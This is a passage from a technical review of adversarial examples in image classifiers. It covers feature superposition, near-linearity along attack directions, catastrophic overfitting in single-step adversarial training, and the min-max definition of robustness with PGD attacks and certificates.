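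For example, a network can store five features in two dimensions by pointing them at the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, and the others have −0.81. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i, reading out the first feature gives

a₁ + 0.31(a₂ + a₅) − 0.81(a₃ + a₄).

Every term after a₁ is interference. An attacker who raises a₂ and a₅ by 0.1 and lowers a₃ and a₄ by 0.1 increases the reading by 0.22 without changing the first feature. With hundreds of overlapping features, much smaller changes could have the same effect. This is the same arithmetic as in the 2014 linear argument, applied to features inside the network instead of pixels.

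Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress and reconstruct artificial features. They then attacked the networks by changing each input by up to one tenth of the average input length, measured by Euclidean distance. As the features became rarer, the networks used superposition, representing more features than they had dimensions. Vulnerability rose more than threefold and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Unlimited training data would not remove this weakness, since superposition is the best solution to the task. The researchers hesitated to speculate about how much superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

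Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, made the stronger claim that superposition could be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, varying how often the features appeared. With the type of attack Elhage and colleagues used, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. Adversarial training reduced both. But vulnerability fell when features paired up in opposite directions, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

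The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody could measure or change superposition in them exactly. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a network's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of features, on ImageNet-trained ResNet18 networks with different levels of robustness. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks, which they interpreted as a sign of less superposition. They could not think of another cause, but robust networks' activations may simply vary in fewer ways. They also found that PGD raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while FGSM raised it only to 128. Since FGSM also fools ordinary networks, an attack probably doesn't need to activate many extra features.

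Later work complicates the link between superposition and adversarial training. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that adversarial training can lead networks to represent more features when the task is simple and they have spare capacity, and fewer when capacity is tight. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) combines the two accounts into one in which adversarial training drops non-robust features, so the network has fewer features to store and they overlap less. If that is right, a fall in superposition after adversarial training does not show that superposition caused the fragility, because the fall could be a by-product of losing the fragile features.

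### Superposition in image classifiers

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, began with a toy task in which they could recompute the true label after any perturbation. Each input has k groups of numbers, and the correct class is the group with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input to m dimensions before classifying it. When m equalled k, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples, because any perturbation that changed the network's prediction also changed the correct class. When m was 2, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. The network was linear in both cases, so linearity alone did not make it vulnerable. However, adding classes also makes the task harder, which may account for part of the fall.

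For these networks, they derived the perturbation that most favours class b over class a. It is proportional to Wᵀ(w_b − w_a), where W maps the input into the m dimensions and w_a and w_b are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. PGD found nearly the same perturbation, with an average cosine of 0.92 to 0.97. This agreement does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability, because the formula is the gradient of a linear network and would hold without any superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reaches the same conclusion about the formula.

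The toy results on transfer are more informative. When the features in the training data were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When some features tended to appear together in pairs, 33% transferred. When a pattern of correlations linked all the classes, the networks arrived at nearly identical arrangements and 98% transferred. This adds a step to the feature explanation, because networks may need to learn similar overlaps between features, as well as the same features, for an attack to transfer.

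Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. An attack meant to make the model classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", roughly as predicted from the overlaps between the class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Some of this correlation is built in, because every change to the ten class scores has to pass through the narrow layer, and two dimensions allow very few patterns of change.

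Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten raised accuracy on normal images from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under attack with a max-norm budget of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that the vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity. It is also evidence against overlap in that layer as the main cause, since reducing the overlap barely reduced the vulnerability. Superposition in earlier layers, which they did not measure, could still be responsible. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

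One of their side experiments suggests a sharper test of why attacks transfer. They fine-tuned a transformer pretrained on 14 million other images. It reached nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the order of its class directions differed for each random start. Attacks should transfer poorly between these fine-tuned networks if transfer depends on shared overlaps between classes, whereas the order should make little difference if shared features are enough.

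## Whether networks are linear over the distance an attack covers

The linear explanation depends on a factual claim, that a network behaves much like a linear function between an image and its adversarial example. The claim has at least three versions:

- The network is exactly linear over that distance, so the image and the adversarial example lie on the same linear piece.
- The gradient at the image predicts the effect of the perturbation η well enough for one step to work.
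- The decision boundary near the image is nearly flat.

Exact linearity would nearly guarantee both that the gradient predicts changes in the score accurately and that the decision boundary is flat, but either can hold without it. A function with thousands of tiny kinks can stay very close to a straight line, and a boundary can be perfectly flat while the score bends. For example, if the score is z³, where z is a weighted sum of the inputs, the label changes on the flat surface z = 0, yet the score is four times as steep at z = 2 as at z = 1. FGSM relies only on the gradient's prediction. Paiton and colleagues' measurements rule out a boundary that is flat as a whole, although experiments with random noise suggest that small stretches of it are close to flat.

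### Counting the linear pieces

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so anyone who has its weights can check directly where it is exactly linear. Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur's *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* gives a method for finding every linear piece along the straight line between two inputs. As the input moves along the line at a steady rate, the number each first-layer unit receives changes at a steady rate too. A ReLU bends only where that number crosses zero, and simple arithmetic locates the crossing. If one unit's number goes from −1 to 2 and another's goes from 4 to −2, the first unit switches on a third of the way along and the second switches off two thirds of the way along, so these two units divide the line into three pieces. Within each piece, the first layer's output moves in a straight line, so the same arithmetic finds the crossings in the second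 layer, and then in each later layer. The calculation often takes seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units.

Sotoudeh and Thakur drew lines from MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to FGSM examples that fooled the network. The lines crossed many linear pieces, so the networks were not exactly linear over that distance. Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the number of pieces per unit of distance along these lines with the number in a random direction. On one of the two datasets, the median ratio for ordinary networks was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ranged from 0.99 to 1.76.

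Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that adversarial examples lie in "unusually non-linear directions". A ratio of 1.36 is weak support for that conclusion, especially since about a quarter of the lines had no more pieces than a random one. The dot-product argument also predicts some extra pieces, because an attack direction lines up with the weights and so should shift the units' inputs further than a random direction does, pushing more of them across zero.

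The number of pieces is also a poor measure of how far a network departs from a straight line. For example, a network might have one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units with random weights, and its input might have 784 values and a Euclidean length of 28. A random step of length 1 turns this input by about two degrees, which switches about 1.1% of the units on or off, so the step crosses more than a hundred pieces. But each switch adds or removes only one of about 5,000 active terms, and together they change the gradient by only about 15% of its length.

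### The slope along the perturbation

Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that the 2014 argument does not need exact linearity, so they also measured how much the gradient changes. They compared the gradient at each image with the gradients on the pieces between the image and its FGSM version, and found an average difference of more than 250% across all the images tested. They took this as further evidence against the linear explanation, because a straight-line prediction made at the image would be inaccurate.

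However, most of a gradient has no bearing on the attack. The change in a function f along the step depends only on its slope in the direction of η:

f(x + η) − f(x) = average of g(x + tη)·η, as t goes from 0 to 1.

Only the part of the gradient parallel to η affects the slope along η. Suppose the gradient at some later point equals the original gradient plus an error 2.5 times as long, pointing in a random direction. With 784 inputs, a random vector typically has only about 1/28 of its length along any given direction, so the error raises or lowers the slope along η by about 0.09 of the original gradient's length. If the original gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed, the original slope along an FGSM step is about 0.8 of that length. A 250% error in the gradient would then change the slope along the step by only about 11%.

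The real errors may not be random. If the gradient tended to turn against the step, the straight-line prediction would fail badly, and the 250% figure is consistent with both this and random errors. A lemma in Bubeck and colleagues' proof shows that if the gradient changes by at most some fraction of its length within reach of the step, the straight-line prediction is wrong by at most the same fraction. A change of less than 100% therefore guarantees that the step moves the output the right way. A larger change, such as 250%, removes the guarantee but doesn't show that the step fails. Montanari and Wu needed near-linearity only along the gradient. They proved their theorem even for units whose response curves have kinks, so this near-linearity doesn't depend on smooth units.

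Sotoudeh and Thakur's method could directly test the second version of the claim on trained networks. The slope along η is constant within each piece, so the method gives the exact change in the correct class's lead over its closest rival. This change could then be divided by the change predicted from the gradient.

A test of linearity should use class scores, because the loss is nonlinear even for a linear network. In the earlier logistic regression example, an attack lowered the activation from 5 to −4.8. The loss starts at 0.007, and extrapolating linearly from its gradient at the image gives a rise of 0.07. The actual rise is 4.8, about 70 times larger, and the gradient becomes about 150 times longer. Yet the model's activation is exactly linear in its input, and FGSM finds the best possible perturbation because the gradient never changes direction.

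For large trained networks, a single step is enough to cause errors on many images but poor at finding the worst perturbation. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, attacked Inception v3, an ordinary ImageNet network, with a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The attack raised the network's error to 69.6%. But on 1,000 test images, the single step reached only about 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack reached. (The paper says "within 19%" of the optimum, but it treats a fall to 7% as worse, so the figure must be the share reached.) The single-step and multi-step perturbations had an average cosine of 0.13, which is far above the 0.002 or so expected by chance for images of this size, but far below what a linear network would show.

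### Why a single step fools a random network

The theorems about random networks explain how a network can have many kinks and still be fooled by one gradient step. When the input has many dimensions, a random function's output is small compared with how steeply it changes, so a short step can change its sign. A linear function w·x with random weights is a simple example. The weights are independent of the n-dimensional input x, so w and x are almost perpendicular, and w·x is typically only about 1/√n of the product of their lengths. A step against w lowers the output by the length of w per unit of distance, so the output crosses zero after a distance of about 1/√n of the input's length.

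Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the first theorem of this kind for networks with several layers, each much narrower than the one before. Their attacker follows the gradient continuously, or in many small steps. The proof shows that the gradient stays large everywhere near the input, so the output keeps falling until it changes sign, but it doesn't require the gradient to keep the same direction. A network could therefore be far from linear and still be fragile for this reason, so the theorem supports the linear account less strongly than the later theorems do.

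The single-step result of Bubeck and colleagues needs the gradient to stay nearly constant. They say that in a ReLU network, the gradient jumps at very small distances, as individual units switch on or off. Over distances that are larger but still short compared with the input's length, these jumps largely average out and the function is essentially linear. At distances comparable to the input's length, the function may be very complicated. They also note that, in a random ReLU network, an attacker could use the same direction for every input, as one would expect if the function were close to linear.

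*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the single-step result to any fixed number of layers and a wide range of layer widths. The paper also proves that some limit on depth is necessary, because when the number of layers grows fast enough with the number of inputs, a random ReLU network computes a nearly constant function and has no adversarial examples.

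Bartlett and colleagues left open whether training preserves this near-linearity. In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. They scaled the images to a length of 28 so that the theory's typical distance would be 1. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units. This is about the distance the theory suggests, but other explanations also predict short distances.

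Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, studied networks closer to trained ones. In "lazy" training, a very wide network fits its data while each unit's weights barely move from their random starting values. Wang and colleagues proved that, with high probability over the starting weights, an attacker can make any two-layer ReLU network in this regime wrong on at least 90% of inputs, whatever the data. The attack takes a single gradient step, again about 1/√n of the input's length. The result holds for any weights this close to their starting values, so adversarial training can't help unless it moves them further away.

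In their experiments, accuracy under attack rose when the weights could move further from their starting values. So the theorem extends the random-network argument to some trained networks, but its conclusion appears to weaken as training changes the weights more. "Lazy" training makes a network nearly linear in its weights but not necessarily in its input, so the proof has to establish near-linearity in the input separately.

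### Single-step training and its collapse

Training can change how linear a network is. In 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reported the first results of training with FGSM. Half of the training loss came from ordinary images and half from FGSM examples made for the current version of the model. With this training, a maxout network's error on MNIST under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

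In hindsight, it is odd that FGSM examples made for the original network fooled the new one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples made with the new network's own gradient. An attacker who knows the network's gradient should do better than one who uses another network's, unless the gradient has become a poor predictor of which perturbations cause errors.

Tramèr and colleagues found a much larger effect of this kind on ImageNet and explained it. Single-step training minimizes the loss at one point near each image, chosen using the model's own gradient. A model can reach a low training loss if its loss is low everywhere within the budget, which would make it robust. But the training loss can also be low because the loss curves sharply close to the image, so that the gradient points towards a harmless place. Tramèr and colleagues call this second solution a degenerate minimum,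 and compare it to a system that earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted.

They compared the ordinary Inception v3 with a version trained on single-step attacks. The error rates are for a budget of 16/256.

| Measurement | Ordinary network | After single-step training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the multi-step loss that one step reaches | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine between single-step and multi-step perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
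| Average length of the input gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Error under a single-step attack using its own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Error under a single-step attack made for Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |

The trained network resisted attacks made with its own gradient better than attacks made for a different network. The loss had become so curved around the images that the gradient no longer led to the worst perturbations. The loss had not become flat, because the gradient was larger than before. The result is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients uninformative without removing the adversarial examples.

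On smaller images, the change can be sudden. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) called it catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracked it in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with a budget of 8/255. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, accuracy under PGD, the many-step attack, fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

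Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so one step found perturbations almost as harmful as many steps did. The network was therefore close to linear, in the sense that FGSM needs, while it was partly robust. After the collapse, it was strongly curved and had no robustness to PGD. If being too linear were the whole problem, the network should have been more robust after the collapse than before it.

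The collapse can happen even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters, and showed that one filter alone can make the network highly non-linear near an image.

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi et al., 2026) examines the loss surface after a collapse. For a model trained with steps of 8/255, accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply at steps of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. The model had learned to classify points near where the training attacks landed, but not points between there and the original image. PGD can find these misclassified points because it takes smaller steps. The loss was strongly non-linear even along the FGSM direction, so here the non-linearity does affect the slope that matters for the attack.

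Researchers disagree about why training moves a network into this state. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the perturbation as a backdoor trigger, the hidden pattern that makes a sabotaged model give a chosen answer. This is plausible because FGSM computes the perturbation using the correct label, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. It would also explain why, as Teymourian and colleagues describe, a collapsed model sometimes classifies FGSM examples more accurately than unaltered images.

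Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, offers a different account. Pan saved the weights every 100 batches during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights remained robust throughout. Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along the path, but about 70% or more of the robustness disappeared. On this view, the weights drift in a direction that the training loss barely penalizes, and the collapsed solution isn't a better one.

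That is hard to reconcile with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's finding that FGSM accuracy doubled, which should have lowered the training loss considerably. But Pan's path starts from averaged weights, which may already have had a lower loss than the raw weights before the collapse. Tramèr and colleagues' account requires only that the degenerate solution have a low training loss, so it could still correctly describe where networks end up even if Pan is right about the path they take.

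Pan also shows that a weak test can hide the problem. After the collapse, the model still had 86% accuracy against a three-step attack with steps of 2/255, but the ten-step attack broke it.

### Random starts, noise and other remedies

The best-known remedy is to begin at a random point within the budget and take the FGSM step from there. With this change, Wong and colleagues needed six minutes to train a CIFAR-10 classifier to 45% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 8/255. An earlier fast method had needed ten hours to reach the same accuracy.

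Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps because it makes the training perturbations more varied. FGSM always moves every pixel by the full budget, so without a random start its perturbations all lie at the corners of the permitted box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training with PGD but pushing every perturbation out to a corner. Reducing the variety in this way did not lower accuracy under attack, which was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training.

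Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation. Part of the step cancels the random displacement, and clipping removes whatever goes beyond the budget. For a budget ε, step size α and n inputs, the typical Euclidean length is about

√n · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

With a random start and the recommended step of α = 1.25ε, the perturbation's length is 0.89ε√n, compared with ε√n for plain FGSM. At a budget of 8/255, the random start shortens the perturbation about as much as reducing the plain FGSM step to 7/255. The error of a straight-line prediction grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the gradient is more reliable over a shorter step.

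If this is right, a shorter step should work without any randomness. When training was stopped before any collapse, plain FGSM gave 36.35% accuracy under PGD with the full step and 45.35% with a step of 7/255, close to the 45.60% from a random start. This is good evidence that the noise helps by keeping the attack within the range where the network is nearly linear. It also explains why a random start fails at larger budgets. It raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was again 0%.

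According to Teymourian and colleagues, a later method by de Jorge and colleagues (2022) uses larger random noise and no longer clips the result to the budget. Without clipping, the perturbation tends to be longer, so the length argument can't fully explain why noise helps.

Other remedies encourage linearity more directly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty, GradAlign, that is smaller when the network's gradient at an image points in nearly the same direction as its gradient at a random nearby point. With this penalty, FGSM training avoided collapse at larger perturbation budgets and came closer to the results of PGD training.

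SORA, a method from Teymourian and colleagues, adjusts the step size during training using the ratio of the loss's slope along the FGSM direction after the step to its slope before the step. This slope is the only part of the gradient that affects the attack, and training already computes everything needed for the ratio. SORA allows longer steps when the ratio is near 1, which means the loss is close to linear along the step, and shortens them when the ratio falls. It also draws a random step size for each input value, which stops the model from fitting one particular distance. A related measure, the cosine between the gradients before and after the step, began to drop about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

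*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) changes the norm that defines the step, so that pixels with larger gradients can move further than others. Combined with random noise and a penalty on changes in the output, this method reached 49.62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Training with an FGSM step and the same noise and penalty collapsed in one of three runs.

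Pan's remedy follows from the observation about averaged weights. After each pass through the training data, it checks accuracy under PGD and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy has dropped too far. The training method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the reset but in none with it, and accuracy under AutoAttack then averaged 50.45%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the method with the reset slightly beat multi-step training using about half the computation. The reset doesn't prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually drift too. Pan therefore combines the reset with penalties that keep the outputs for an image and its perturbed version close together.

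Tramèr and colleagues instead trained on adversarial examples made for other, fixed networks. The model being trained can't weaken these attacks by curving its own loss surface. The method improved resistance to transferred attacks, as intended, but this is a weaker kind of robustness than resisting an attacker who knows the network.

### Why penalising non-linearity makes networks more robust

Some defences improve robustness without adversarial training by making networks more linear, which should make them less robust if excessive linearity is why they fail. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalise the curvature of the loss, and Qin and colleagues penalise its departure from a straight-line prediction. According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, the first method measures curvature using the FGSM point, while the second searches in several steps for the nearby point where linearity fails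 most. Because of this search, the second method needs about as much computation as PGD training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion add that neither method is more robust than standard adversarial training.

Adversarial training has a similar effect. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance in networks trained with PGD or with DiffAI, a method designed to make robustness provable. The largest reductions came from DiffAI. They left open whether fewer pieces make a network robust or robustness reduces the number of pieces.

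A short calculation shows why linearity of the loss helps. Let r be the largest error that the straight-line prediction J(x) + g·η makes anywhere within the budget. Now step in the direction that should lower the loss the most, −ε sign(g). The prediction there is J(x) − ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). The true loss can't be negative, and the prediction is wrong by at most r, so

ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) ≤ J(x) + r.

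The left-hand side is also the most that the straight-line prediction can rise within the budget. Adding the starting loss and the largest possible error gives

worst loss ≤ 2J(x) + 2r.

Suppose a network gives the correct label 99.3% probability, so that J(x) is 0.007. To misclassify the image, it must give the correct label a probability of one half or less, so the loss must be at least 0.69. By the inequality, r must then be at least 0.34. An adversarial example for a confidently classified image therefore always requires the loss to be nonlinear. If training makes the loss small at the image and nearly linear around it, the loss must also be nearly flat there.

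This is consistent with the dot-product argument, which is about scores rather than loss. The logistic regression model above has an exactly linear score, but its loss rises by 4.8, compared with the 0.07 predicted from the gradient. A penalty on the non-linearity of the loss would therefore be large for that model, and would push it towards a score that changes less under attack, which is also the remedy that follows from the dot-product argument.

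A classifier's vulnerability to small perturbations depends on how steep the score is relative to the correct class's lead, as in Tanay and Griffin's ratio objection. Dividing every weight by ten doesn't make it less vulnerable, because the lead shrinks by the same factor as the slope. Tanay and Griffin's classifier for half-noise images is exactly linear, but small perturbations can't fool it because its lead is large relative to its slope.

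"Too linear" is therefore a misleading summary of the 2014 argument. Adversarial examples are possible because the score is steep enough for a small change to the image to erase the winning class's lead, and near-linearity makes them easy to find. The phrase also suggests the wrong remedy, which is to make models less linear. The defences described here gained robustness by making the loss more linear near the images.

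## Robustness defined as the worst loss within a set of perturbations

Researchers now usually define a robust classifier as one whose loss stays low under the worst permitted perturbation of each input. This definition grew out of a training method that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested in 2014. They attacked a network with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) during training and found that this made it harder to fool and more accurate on unperturbed digits.

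### Training on FGSM examples

If J(x) is the loss on an image x with its correct label and g is the input gradient there, the 2014 method minimises

½ J(x) + ½ J(x + ε sign(g)),

averaged over the training images, with new FGSM examples at every update. The equal weighting was a first guess that worked well enough for the researchers to leave it alone.

On MNIST, adversarial training cut the test error of a maxout network with 240 units per layer from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 digits. A network with 1,600 units per layer overfitted slightly under ordinary training, with 1.14% error, but adversarial training reduced its error to an average of 0.782% over five runs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* describes this as the best result reported for models that have no information about which pixels are neighbours, although it was statistically indistinguishable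 from another method's 0.79%.

Adversarial training reduced the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its remaining wrong answers was still 81.4%. These figures cover only one attack. A general claim about robustness must account for the worst perturbation within the budget, which can be calculated with a formula for logistic regression.

### The exact worst case for logistic regression

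The two classes are y = +1 and y = −1. The model's loss on an input x is ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where b is a constant and ζ(z) = log(1 + exp(z)) increases with z. The quantity y(w·x + b) is the correct class's lead over the other class, and it is positive when the model is right.

By the dot-product argument, an attacker with a max-norm budget of ε can lower the lead by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + … + |wₙ|, by choosing η = −εy sign(w). Since ζ always rises, the worst loss is

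ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)).

The paper instead prints ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), which is the same only when y = 1. When y = −1, this formula subtracts ε‖w‖₁ where it should add that term, so it gives the loss after the perturbation that lowers the loss most. The error comes from taking the sign of the gradient to be −sign(w) for both classes.

The formula resembles an ℓ1 penalty, which discourages large weights by adding λ‖w‖₁ to the loss. But here the penalty is inside ζ, so its effect fades when the lead is large enough. Dividing the lead by ‖w‖₁ gives d, the max-norm distance from the input to the decision boundary (negative if the input is on the wrong side), and the worst loss becomes ζ(‖w‖₁(ε − d)). Scaling up all the weights therefore raises the worst loss for inputs closer to the boundary than ε and lowers it for inputs further away, whereas an ℓ1 penalty discourages large weights in both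 cases.

In the earlier example with 784 pixels and an average weight of 0.05, ‖w‖₁ is 39.2 and ε‖w‖₁ is 9.8. An image with a lead of 5 has a worst loss of 4.8, and one with a lead of 15 has a worst loss of 0.005. An ℓ1 penalty with λ = 0.25 would add 9.8 to the loss for each image.

Adversarial training of maxout networks worked well at ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 kept training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but did not improve its test error.

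### The min-max definition

Deep networks have no such formula, but the worst loss is still a well-defined quantity. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the goal of training. Let θ stand for the network's weights and S for the set of permitted perturbations. The goal is to

minimise over θ: E[max over η in S of L(θ, x + η, y)],

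where L is the loss and E is the average over inputs and their labels. This average worst loss is the adversarial risk. (An average over S in place of the maximum would measure resistance to random noise instead.)

The attacker solves the inner maximisation and the defender solves the outer minimisation. FGSM is a crude solution to the inner problem, and the 2014 training method is a crude solution to the full problem. The definition adds a standard that doesn't depend on any particular attack. If the adversarial risk is close to zero, almost no permitted perturbation can fool the network, including those nobody has thought of yet.

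Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote about them in 1939. Others had also applied the idea to adversarial examples before them. In 2015, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban proposed one version, and Huang, Xu, Schuurmans and Szepesvári proposed another. According to Mądry and colleagues, both groups considered the inner problem hard and used only one-step attacks. Shaham's group tested its networks only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. No network can be truly robust at that ε, because an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey.

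### Solving the attacker's problem

Mądry and colleagues solved the inner problem approximately with PGD. The attack starts at a random point in the permitted set and repeats

x ← clip(x + α sign(g)),

where g is the input gradient at the current point, α is the step size, and clipping returns every value to within ε of the original. For CIFAR-10 they trained with seven steps of 2 and a budget of 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. A pixel with an original value of 100 must then stay between 92 and 108. If it starts at 105 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 107 and then to 109, which clipping brings back to 108.

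The loss surface has many local maxima, so PGD could easily stop at a poor one. To see how often this happens, the researchers ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the permitted box, yet their losses were nearly the same. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. However, the searches could all have missed a rare perturbation with a much higher loss.

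Some adversarial perturbations have a negative dot product with the gradient at the original image. The 2014 linear explanation implies that only perturbations with a positive dot product can do harm, so it misses some that an attacker can use.

### Why training on the worst perturbation works

The defender has to lower the worst loss, but the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had already noticed this difficulty with FGSM. The derivative of the sign function, which FGSM uses, is zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient descent doesn't account for how the perturbation changes with the weights.

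Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, gives conditions under which training can ignore how the worst perturbation changes with the weights. The set S must be closed and bounded, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights must vary continuously with both the weights and the perturbation. If these conditions hold and only one perturbation η* attains the maximum, the gradient of the worst loss is the gradient of the ordinary loss at x + η*. Training can then find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed and update the weights as if x + η* were a normal training image.

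The guarantee fails when several perturbations tie for the worst loss. Mądry and colleagues state that any of them gives a direction in which the worst loss falls, but their proof shows only that it rises in the opposite direction, which doesn't imply the first claim. For a counterexample, take a logistic regression in which one pixel is always black and has a weight of zero. Brightening or darkening the pixel by ε makes no difference (ignoring the limits on pixel values), so the two perturbations tie. If the attack happens to brighten it in images of one class, gradient descent moves the weight away from zero, so that brightness there counts as evidence for that class. The attacker can then darken the pixel instead, and the pixel now adds to the worst loss, which it didn't before.

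Real networks also break the other conditions. ReLU units are not differentiable at zero, and PGD finds only local maxima. With a local maximum, the argument guarantees progress only against the perturbation that PGD found. The better evidence is that the loss under PGD fell steadily throughout training.

### Capacity and the first results

A robust decision boundary has to keep a whole box of points around each image on the same side, so it may need to be more complicated than one that only separates the images. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the smallest MNIST networks could learn to classify the digits with ordinary training, but with PGD training they gave every image the same label. On CIFAR-10, they compared a standard residual network with one ten times as wide, allowing perturbations of up to 8/255.

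| Network | Training images | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, FGSM | Accuracy, 20-step PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Unaltered | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

With PGD training, widening the network raised accuracy on unaltered images by 7.9 points but accuracy against PGD attacks by only 2.1, so the added capacity mostly recovered ordinary accuracy that had been lost through robust training.

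The networks trained on FGSM examples classified those examples better than unaltered images but had no resistance to PGD, another case of single-step training collapsing. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had already seen the higher accuracy on FGSM examples when they applied adversarial training to ImageNet. They called it label leaking, because the perturbation can reveal the correct label.

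The MNIST results were much better. At ε = 0.3, a PGD-trained network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack. Part of the reason is that its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight, so it only compared pixels with a few thresholds. An attacker cannot change a filter's output through a pixel that is more than ε below its threshold. This suits digits, which are almost entirely black and white, but not photographs. Thresholding was not enough on its own, since PGD fooled a normally trained network with similar hand-built features on every test image.

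### Attacks and certificates

The measured accuracy of that MNIST network fell as stronger attacks gave better estimates of its worst case. It was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD from each of 20 random starts.

The loss from any permitted perturbation is at most the maximum, so an attack gives a lower bound on the adversarial risk and an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate proves that no permitted perturbation can change the label the network assigns to a given image, for example because the network has a small Lipschitz constant. The share of images that are both correctly classified and certified is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy. If an attack fools a network on 40 of 100 images and certificates cover 35 of the others, robust accuracy is between 35% and 60%. For logistic regression the two bounds are equal, because FGSM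 attains the exact maximum loss.

Most published robust accuracies are measured by running attacks, so apart from sampling error they are upper bounds on the true value. Some early ones were far too high. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019) lists five CIFAR-10 defences that relied on masked gradients, and whose accuracy fell to between 0% and 15% under better attacks by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner.

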